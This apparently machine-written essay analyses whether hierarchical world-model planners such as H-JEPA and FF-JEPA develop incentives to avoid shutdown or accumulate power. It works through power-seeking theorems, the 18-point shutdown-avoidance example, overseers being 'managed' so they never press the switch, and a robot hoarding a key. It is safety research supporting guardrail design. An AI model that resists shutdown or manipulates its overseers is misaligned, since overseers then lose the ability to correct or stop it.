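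The objection to curiosity and hunger does not apply to the planners built so far. RoboJEPA has neither, and its only objective is a distance to a photograph. The objection to learned guardrails is more serious for future planners, because nobody can write "don't hurt people" as a distance, and a network used instead would have to score scenes that were not in its training data. Byrnes does not think the problem is hopeless. Human brains contain something that makes most people care about others, and Byrnes guesses that it would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode to write down, though nobody knows what those lines are.

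### The argument that needs no count

Byrnes's solar cell example contains an argument that does not depend on counting objectives. If a robot has a given goal that takes time to reach, it will do worse at that goal if somebody switches it off halfway. This is true whether or not most other goals would favor staying on.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) develops this argument and calls people's standing ability to stop or change an agent a veto. If a goal requires an agent to keep operating for some period, shutdown before the end of that period lowers the goal's expected attainment because of what the goal itself requires. Suppose the robot needs 20 steps to bring the cup, and there is a 1% chance at each step that someone switches it off. It then succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Preventing shutdown would raise its chance of success by up to 18 percentage points.

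Gallow has argued against the counting arguments that randomly selected desires produce only biases toward certain choices, and that the strength of these biases depends on how one draws the desires. He does not find a bias toward survival. Clark's argument avoids this objection because it draws no desires at random. However, it gives only the direction of an incentive, which Clark concedes is not a prediction. If preventing shutdown would set the robot back more than 18 points on its goal, it has no reason to do it.

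Unlike the count, the direct argument also shows which goals matter. One goal photograph might show a cup standing on a shelf, and another might show a gripper holding the cup in the air. Once the cup is on the shelf, cutting the power changes nothing in the picture, so preventing a power cut would not help the planner reach its goal. If the gripper opens when the power fails, the second goal requires power for as long as it remains the goal. Developers could favor goals that stay achieved without the robot and build grippers that hold on when they lose power.

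The planner's incentive to prevent a stop also depends on its world model. With a 1% chance of a stop at each step, a deterministic world model will normally predict a future without one, so the planner expects to succeed either way and gains nothing from prevention. LeCun's proposed design has a version for uncertain worlds, in which the planner considers several possible futures and optimizes for the average or the worst case. Averaging would bring back the 18 points. Worst-case planning would treat a stop with a 1% chance as if it were certain, which makes the planner more careful around people but also gives it more reason to keep them away from the switch.

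Even with a very good model of the room, a planner can fail to account for some kinds of veto. An owner can stop the task by replacing the goal photograph, and the planner will pursue the new goal in its next cycle. While it plans for the old goal, it treats its own later actions as already settled and scores them all by the old photograph, so the cost does not include the possibility of a replacement. A person walking over to change the photograph therefore does not lower any plan's score, and the planner has no reason to block the way. This would change if the world model learned to predict that a robot's actions change when its photograph does. For present planners, replacing the goal looks like a safer way to stop them than cutting the power.

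Clark's argument covers only agents that treat their goal as settled, and so do not regard an override as evidence about what the goal should be or as a correction of their own mistakes. An agent that is uncertain about its objective can, under some conditions, prefer to let people stop it, because being stopped gives it information about that objective. LeCun's planner can do nothing except fulfill the goal it has been given, so it depends entirely on its guardrails for the safety that uncertainty might otherwise help provide.

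A guardrail about human welfare would achieve only part of this. Clark points out that a goal that includes people's welfare rules out killing them but not managing them, for example by persuading the few who control the switch never to use it. Suppose that welfare simply adds up with equal weight for each person, that the harm stays with the overseers and that the agent's goal is settled. Harm to the overseers then counts only in proportion to their number, which is one part in 80 million for 100 overseers among 8 billion people. The penalty for capturing them is tiny compared with what the agent might gain, which is the earlier problem of size again. A guardrail that protects the switch itself does not depend on how many people control it.

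Thorstad would add that even when staying on helps with the cup, we need to know the agent's other goals and their weights before concluding that it will try to stay on. This is right, and it is also the argument for guardrails. People can at least inspect the goals and weights of a planner with a fixed cost function, which may not be possible with a trained policy.

### Costs that training has only partly fixed

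The cost is harder to inspect when parts of it are neural networks. A guardrail trained on rated videos, a terminal value function and a learned distance all match their training data, but many different functions match the same data and disagree elsewhere. Counting objectives becomes relevant again because nobody deliberately chose among these functions.

For agents trained by reinforcement learning, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behavior in training is optimal. The paper's example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end both fit the agent's behavior. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the trained agent ignores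 it and runs to the end.

In the theorem, the trained agent faces a new situation where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it never saw in training.

1. Pick a state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. Let V be the expected number of visits to it, with later visits discounted by γ. If γ is high enough, V is greater than 1.
2. The agent visits the shutdown state only once. So if shutdown is optimal, the shutdown state must have a higher score than the state with V visits.
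3. Swap the two scores. Staying on now collects the high score V times, and shutdown collects the low score once, so shutdown is no longer optimal.
4. The swap changes only scores of states that were not in the training data. The new reward function therefore fits the training just as well as the old one.

Each such state gives a different swap. If there are n of them, at least n times as many goals favor avoiding shutdown as favor shutdown, so the share that favor avoiding it is at least n/(n + 1), leaving ties aside. For the cleaning robot in an unfamiliar house with two rooms, this lower bound is two thirds. The required γ rises with distance. For a room that the robot enters at its second step and then stays in, V = γ/(1 − γ), so γ must exceed 0.5. For a room it enters at its tenth step, γ must exceed about 0.82.

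The guarantee understates the effect in this setting because, in Krakovna and Kramar's version, the agent collects the score for Off only once. With γ = 0.9, V is 9 for each room, so Off has to score more than nine times as much as the better room to be worth choosing. With uniform random scores, that happens for fewer than one objective in 240. In Turner and colleagues' version, the agent stays in Off and collects its score at every step, so Off is optimal far more often. Both conventions are valid, but shares from the two papers aren't directly comparable. Planners that score only the last predicted state follow neither convention exactly. They count each outcome's score once, so the share for the two rooms is exactly two thirds.

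Krakovna and Kramar make six assumptions: the agent learns a goal, training picks that goal at random from the set of compatible goals, states and actions are finite, rewards are nonnegative, the discount factor is high, and the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Clark notes that this replaces the assumption of optimal behavior for an arbitrary objective with an assumption about how training selects goals, which is still an idealization.

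The theorems' assumptions are not equally plausible for a planner and a trained policy. It is doubtful that a trained policy has a goal, but a planner minimizes an explicit cost. A planner with a short horizon and no terminal value function lacks the high discount factor. If such a planner adds up scores over H steps and shutdown is scored once, a room it enters at step k gets H − k + 1 visits, so the swap works only if H is greater than k.

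For learned costs, the weakest assumption is that the cost is chosen at random. Networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so a learned cost will probably score a robot that is off at its Dock almost the same as one waiting there, regardless of which other functions would fit the training data. Counting the compatible costs therefore shows what training has left open, but finding out how the network scores those cases requires testing it.

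The assumption that the robot can't return to familiar states also fails for most robots, which can drive back to rooms they know. Training fixes the scores of those rooms, so no swap can change them. Whether this makes shutdown more or less likely depends on those scores. On a scale from 0 to 10, an unfamiliar Off can't beat a known Kitchen that scores 10, but a randomly scored Off usually beats known rooms that all score 1.

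The proof works only because the shutdown state is new, which also suggests what to put in a learned guardrail's training data. Suppose raters have never seen the owner reach for the switch, and the learned cost gives Off and the two rooms the scores 10, 5 and 0 in an order that training has not determined. The robot then dodges under four of the six orders, as it did without a guardrail. If raters label shutdown on request with a 5, one of the rooms scores 10 in both remaining orders, and the robot always dodges. If they label it with a 10, the robot never dodges. Including shutdown in the training data is therefore not enough, because its score must also exceed any score the network might give to situations nobody has rated. Developers can guarantee this by limiting the network's output to a fixed range and giving shutdown on request the top score at every step for which the robot stays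 off.

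## Planners that set themselves subgoals

People write down a single-level planner's objective or shape it through training data. In a hierarchical planner, every level has its own objective, and people set only the top one. Each lower level minimizes the distance to a subgoal, an intermediate state that the level above chooses. To apply the power-seeking theorems to such a planner, we have to ask which outcomes each level compares and how its objective could vary.

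Hierarchies that set subgoals are older than learned world models. In the early 1990s, Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed "feudal" reinforcement learning, in which managers set subgoals for workers and reward them for reaching those subgoals. According to the survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), the managers work from a description of the situation that omits the details the workers handle. H-JEPA, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, uses both ideas, but each of its levels searches a world model instead of learning a policy from rewards.

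### One planning cycle on four levels

H-JEPA is a stack of world models, each with its own latent space. From lowest to highest, its four levels predict 5, 10, 20 and 40 environment steps ahead at a time. Above the lowest level, the planner chooses macro-actions, each a list of four numbers that summarizes a longer stretch of movement. In AntMaze, the four-level planner has to guide a simulated four-legged robot through a maze to a place shown in a picture.

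1. Encoders turn the current picture and the goal picture into latent states at all four levels.
2. Level 4 searches for three macro-actions of 40 steps each that bring its last predicted state close to the goal.
3. The state that level 4 predicts after its first macro-action, 40 steps ahead, becomes the subgoal for level 3. Level 3 searches for two macro-actions of 20 steps each. It converts its prediction into level 4's latent space to measure the distance.
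4. Level 3's first predicted state, 20 steps ahead, becomes the subgoal for level 2. Level 2's first predicted state, 10 steps ahead, becomes the subgoal for level 1.
5. Level 1 searches for two blocks of five ordinary actions. The robot carries out these ten actions, and every level plans again from a new picture.

The top level, level 4, looks 3 × 40 = 120 steps ahead. The single-level planner that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison looked almost as far, 115 steps, by chaining 23 predictions of 5 steps each. The main difference is the size of the search. The simulated robot takes eight motor commands per step, so the single-level planner has to choose 23 × 5 × 8 = 920 numbers together. Level 4 chooses 12 numbers, levels 3 and 2 choose 8 each, and level 1 chooses 80. Level 4 also chains only three predictions, so its errors have fewer chances to compound.

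The table shows how often planners with one to four levels succeeded on 50 tasks per environment, averaged over three training runs. FourRoom is the maze of four rooms with doorways, Cube is a pick-and-place task, and Push-T is the block-pushing task.

| Levels | Look-ahead on AntMaze (steps) | AntMaze | FourRoom | Cube | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 × 5 = 115 | 18% | 41% | 32% | 40% |
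| 2 | 9 × 10 = 90 | 39% | 81% | 47% | 45% |
| 3 | 5 × 20 = 100 | 73% | 96% | 60% | 17% |
| 4 | 3 × 40 = 120 | 63% | 80% | 55% | 1% |

The gain on AntMaze is large, but the advantage of three levels over four may not be real. When Li and colleagues trained their own copies with the official settings, the same kind of planner reached 59% with three levels and 62% with four. The Cube tasks are so short that the third and fourth levels have a horizon of one step. The planner skips those levels, so the improvement from two levels to three cannot come from extra subgoals.

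On Push-T, more levels made planning much worse. Training the four-level version requires clips of 121 consecutive steps from one episode, and Push-T episodes last 125 steps on average. The four-level version therefore has 14% as many training clips as the single-level model, which Zhang and colleagues consider the likely cause.

Subgoals help partly because a route through a maze often leads away from the goal at first. Along expert trajectories, the latent distance to the final goal often stalled or rose, whereas the distance to the next subgoal fell almost steadily. When Zhang and colleagues had the three-level AntMaze model search only at its lowest level while measuring distance in the top level's latent space, it succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 73% for the full planner, so most of the gain on AntMaze depends on having subgoals. Fetching a key or a spare battery is also a detour,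 so subgoals should help a planner find such actions when a goal requires them.

All these results come from simulations. Zhang and colleagues also tested their planner on video of real robots, but they compared the planned paths with those of human operators and did not run the plans on a robot.

### What the top level chooses between

The top level scores only its last predicted state, so its options are the states its model predicts for step 120. At the fork with two rooms on the left and eight on the right, all ten rooms lie within its first 40-step prediction. With random scores and an exact search, it would go right for four objectives in five, as a single-level planner does once its horizon is long enough. (The examples in this section that name no source are not from the literature.)

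The technician's power cut at step 100 falls within level 4's first plan, leaving plenty of time for the 20 steps of preparation. A short horizon therefore no longer gives protection at the top level, even though level 1 still looks only ten steps ahead.

Looking further ahead takes little extra computation at planning time. With ten levels, the top stride would be 2,560 steps, and three strides would cover 7,680 steps, or about eight and a half minutes at the real robot recordings' rate of 15 steps per second. However, the training clips would have to be at least 7,681 steps long, so the length of the available recordings limits how far ahead such a planner can look.

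Zhang and colleagues also shorten the top level's horizon as an episode's step budget runs out, then drop the level. Any tendency that depends on a long horizon would therefore fade toward the end of an episode in their tests. A robot that works all day has no such episode end, and its developers would probably keep the horizon long.

The count of options covers only the outcomes that level 4's model can represent. H-JEPA's higher levels tend to lose details that change quickly and are hard to predict over a long stride. In AntMaze, they lost the pose of the robot's legs but kept its position. FourRoom contains a second dot that moves on its own and jumps to a random place every 35 steps on average. That dot's position became harder to recover at each higher level, while the agent's position stayed easy to recover.

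A person walking toward the off switch resembles that dot, since the person moves independently and is hard to predict 40 steps ahead. The top level, which looks far enough ahead to prepare for a shutdown, may therefore omit the person, and level 1, which may represent the person, looks only ten steps ahead. This would be a helpful accident, but an unreliable one. The dot never affected the agent, but a person who presses the switch determines where the robot will be 40 steps later. If the recordings include such events, training favors keeping the person in the top level's latent state. Zhang and colleagues also found little loss of detail in Push-T, Cube and the real robot videos, where slow and fast features change at more similar rates.

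The search favors familiar behavior. H-JEPA draws its starting macro-actions from a distribution fitted to 4,000 macro-actions from training. After each adjustment, it limits each of a macro-action's four numbers to the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of those examples. This makes unusual plans less likely but doesn't rule them out, because four numbers within their usual ranges can still form an unusual combination.

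The recordings also affect which distant outcomes the top level can consider. In a test with two levels on AntMaze, planning succeeded most often (67%) when level 1 learned from random exploration and level 2 from purposeful walks toward goals. Swapping the two kinds of data cut success to 2%. If this holds more widely, developers will train top levels mainly on purposeful behavior, and those models will contain the most information about outcomes that somebody has already pursued.

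### A lower level with one fixed subgoal

The theorems about "most objectives" have little bearing on level 1, because in each cycle it has a single objective, the distance to its subgoal. Suppose the subgoal is for the robot to be beside a table in ten steps, and one of two routes brushes against the off switch. If level 1's model predicts the shutdown, it also predicts that this route ends far from the table, so the planner takes the other one. This is Clark's direct argument about shutdown, applied over ten steps, and it doesn't involve counting objectives.

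Level 1 gives no weight to anything beyond the subgoal. If both routes reach the table but a door locks behind the robot on one of them, the two plans have the same cost and the planner may pick either, even if the locked door cuts the robot off from half the building. If level 4 represents the door and has a goal on the other side, it can avoid this by choosing a different subgoal. Otherwise nothing in the planner prevents the robot from losing access.

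Level 1 also does not resist shutdown as such. If the owner's goal photograph shows the robot dark and folded at its Dock, the levels above may hand down a subgoal in which the robot is off, and level 1 then looks for actions that switch the robot off. Level 1 can come to avoid shutdown only because of the subgoals it receives or because it predicts that a shutdown would stop it from reaching them.

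Within a cycle, information passes only downward. If level 1 predicts that it can't reach a subgoal, it gets as close as it can, and level 4's plan doesn't change until the next cycle. Li and colleagues point out that a bad subgoal at one level can therefore misdirect every level below it. In the building with imaginary rooms, a top level that wrongly predicted an opening in the wall would send the robot toward that opening even if level 1's model contained the wall.

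Guardrails at different levels could also detect different things. A subgoal in level 2's latent space may specify where the robot should be but not how its limbs get there, so level 1 may choose a movement that hits somebody's hand. A guardrail at the top might miss this because that level lacks the detail, while a guardrail at the bottom would miss a 60-step plan to disable the switch. This is a good reason to apply guardrails at every level, as LeCun proposes.

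Developers can inspect the subgoals, which they cannot do with a trained policy that has no explicit plan. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to turn latent states back into pictures, which show the maze and the ant's position but blur the ant's legs. On the real robot videos, even the plan with the lowest score decoded into images of a gripper moving toward the right object. However, the planned path was no closer to the human operator's than if the arm had stayed still, so plausible images do not guarantee that the planned movement is good.

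### Doors and other bottlenecks

Long before H-JEPA, researchers looked for useful subgoals in the structure of the environment. *Discovering Temporal Structure* describes bottlenecks as small regions an agent must pass through to reach a larger part of the state space, such as a doorway or a key that opens the next level of a game. Martin Stolle and Doina Precup defined them in 2002 as states an agent visits repeatedly while solving many different goal-reaching tasks. This definition is close to that of a convergent instrumental goal, and Turner and colleagues describe bottleneck states as "convergently instrumental".

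Menache, Mannor and Shimkin (2002), in *Q-Cut*, found bottlenecks without comparing tasks. Their agent recorded its movements as a graph, with states as points and observed transitions as arrows. Each arrow had a capacity, the share of visits to one state after which the agent moved to the next. A standard algorithm then found the set of arrows with the smallest total capacity whose removal would separate a starting state from a target. Q-Cut accepted the cut if it scored well on

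(states on one side × states on the other) / number of connections cut

and the agent then learned a separate routine for reaching the bottleneck.

Q-Cut sets subgoals to speed up learning. In a maze of two rooms, with the goal in the right-hand one, its agent improved noticeably within two or three episodes, whereas an earlier method based on counting visits took about 25. Menache and colleagues explain that an ordinary learning agent wastes much of its effort wandering around the first room.

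Reaching a door can be useful for many different goals. For example, an agent is in a small room with 9 other cells, and a door cell connects that room to a large room of 30 cells. Each of the 40 other cells is equally likely to be the goal. The agent has to go through the door to reach any of the 30 cells in the large room, and the door cell can also be the goal, so reaching the door is useful for 31 of the 40 goals.

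Q-Cut's score identifies the same place using only the map. Separating the small room from the rest cuts one connection and scores 10 × 31 / 1 = 310. If the large room measures 5 by 6 cells, dividing it in half cuts five connections and scores only 26 × 15 / 5 = 78.

H-JEPA's subgoals are states at fixed times, 40, 20 and 10 steps ahead, and it does not search for doors. If the door is 12 steps away and the goal lies deep in a large room beyond it, the subgoals 40 and 20 steps ahead are both on the far side, and the one 10 steps ahead is just short of the door. The planner passes through the door to reach most goals, but the door never appears as a subgoal. Zhang and colleagues suggest training the upper levels on segments of varying length, which might produce more natural subgoals.

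Someone looking for convergent behavior in such a planner should therefore examine whole predicted paths. One could give the planner all 40 goals from the same starting point and record which states most of the paths share. A shared doorway would be no cause for concern, but if the paths toward most goals also included unplugging a camera, developers would want to know why.

### When a useful subgoal is also power

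The doorway is useful for most goals, but walking through it gives the agent almost no additional power as Turner and colleagues define it. If the door works in both directions, the agent can reach all 41 cells from either side. With random scores, a far-sighted agent has a POWER of 41/42, or about 0.98, in both rooms.

If the door is locked, taking the key changes what the agent can do later, whatever its next goal is, unlike a step through an open doorway. Without the key, the agent can reach only the 10 cells of the small room, and its POWER is 10/11, or about 0.91. With the key, its POWER is 0.98. The difference looks small because POWER averages the best available score, and ten cells usually include a fairly good one. The key has a far larger effect on the number of goals the agent can reach, raising it from 9 of the 40 other cells to all 40.

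A goal-conditioned planner could end up holding the key even if no cost rewards having it. Suppose the owner gives the robot one job after another, each with one of the 40 other cells as the goal. The robot needs the key for 31 of them, so the chance that it has picked up the key after two jobs is 1 − (9/40)², or about 95%. The cost favors returning the key if the hook is visible and the goal photograph shows the key hanging there, but nothing favors returning it if the hook is out of view.

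This gradual accumulation differs from a case Thorstad discusses, in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also learned to value collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such mistakes become less likely as systems learn from more varied data. H-JEPA avoids them differently, because it chooses new subgoals in every cycle and a key matters to the search only while the plan for the current goal requires it.

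Holding a key becomes worrying when it limits other people. Suppose there is only one key and a person is also in the small room. While the robot has the key, the person can reach 9 other cells instead of 40. The robot's own POWER does not reflect this, so detecting the problem requires also measuring how much the people around the robot can still do. Turner and colleagues cite game experiments in which an agent that minimized a human player's empowerment became an adversary, while one that maximized it became helpful.

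Thorstad would also ask how far the agent would go. He describes two kinds of misalignment severe enough to matter. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent gives human disempowerment much less negative weight than it should. In rapid swamping, it achieves enough of some other goal to outweigh that negative weight. A planner that only minimizes distance to a photograph gives the person's lost options no weight, which is an extreme case of underweighting. Swamping occurs when a robot gains more by ignoring a guardrail than it loses to the guardrail's penalty.

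A robot with one key in a building of 41 cells cannot disempower humanity, however badly its cost function is specified. A convergent subgoal gives a planner worrying power to the extent that achieving it gives control over outcomes other people need and they cannot easily take that control back. For a very capable planner, the bottlenecks comparable to the key might be computing capacity or administrator access to a network. Tarsney's conclusion about near-absolute power would apply to such cases.

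### Subgoals copied from demonstrations

Some hierarchical planners predict subgoals instead of searching for them. *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the top level with a network that predicts the next subgoal from the current situation. The network trains on latent states sampled every 25 steps from recordings of successful demonstrations, without the actions, so it learns what the scene usually looks like 25 steps later when a task is going well. A lower level then searches the world model of Maes and colleagues for actions that lead to that subgoal.

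FF-JEPA needs no goal image, because the demonstrations already determine the task. One version makes a single prediction of the next subgoal, and the other uses diffusion, which generates a sample by removing noise step by step. Masip and colleagues tested the planner on 256 episodes per setting of Push-T, in which the block always has to end up at the same target. They compared it with the world model of Maes and colleagues, which plans on one level toward a goal image.

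| Planner | Last 25 steps of a demonstration | Last 75 steps | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level with a goal image | 95% | 4% | 0% |
| FF-JEPA, single prediction | 77% | 89% | 81% |
| FF-JEPA, diffusion | 96% | 92% | 82% |

The single-level planner's 4% can't be compared with the 40% that Zhang and colleagues report for their single-level planner on Push-T, because the tasks, step budgets and search methods differ.

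The theorems do not cover the top level of FF-JEPA, because it has no objective to permute and does not compare options. One could permute the demonstrations instead, but that would only count the ways a demonstrator could have behaved, and real demonstrators do not choose their behavior at random. For example, if the Pac-Man demonstrations all showed the same ending, out of three possible, an imitating network would survive in two of the three cases, because two of the endings require survival.

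The subgoals that the network predicts depend on what the demonstrators usually did. If people always fetched the key before starting a job, the network will predict a subgoal with the key in hand even when the job is in the small room. If they left the key on its hook whenever possible, its subgoals will tend to leave it there too. If people did something in 2% of similar situations, a diffusion model should include it in roughly 2% of its subgoals. A planner that optimizes its subgoals would choose the same behavior every time if it lowered the cost, and never if it raised it.

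Masip and colleagues trained the diffusion version on only 200 demonstrations, chosen by a stricter test of success. It succeeded in 76% of random starts, compared with 82% when trained on 8,318 demonstrations. A few people can therefore largely determine which subgoals the planner pursues by recording or selecting 200 examples.

Filtering episodes for success also removes those in which an operator stopped the robot halfway through a task. The network then learns only from episodes that continued to the end, and after an interruption it will predict subgoals for finishing the task. This doesn't teach the robot to resist being stopped, because the successful demonstrations contain no resistance, unless the people controlling the robot had worked around somebody who wanted it to stop.

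FF-JEPA's subgoals come from imitation, but its lower level searches up to 25 steps ahead for actions that minimize the distance to the subgoal, which is a latent state. This objective does not require the robot to move as the demonstrators did. If a person stands in the way, imitation determines where the robot tries to go, and the search determines how it tries to get there. The direct argument about shutdown also applies to this search, for shutdowns that its model predicts within those 25 steps.

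The imitation can also fail. In one common failure, the predicted subgoal looked right, but the agent drifted away from it, in one case out of bounds, and never recovered. In other cases the network produced a subgoal image with no agent in it, and the lower level then pursued an objective that no demonstrator had held.

Copying subgoals from demonstrations also removes one of the safer ways to stop a planner, which is to replace its goal photograph. FF-JEPA has no goal photograph, so its owner has to switch it off or give it a top level trained on different demonstrations.
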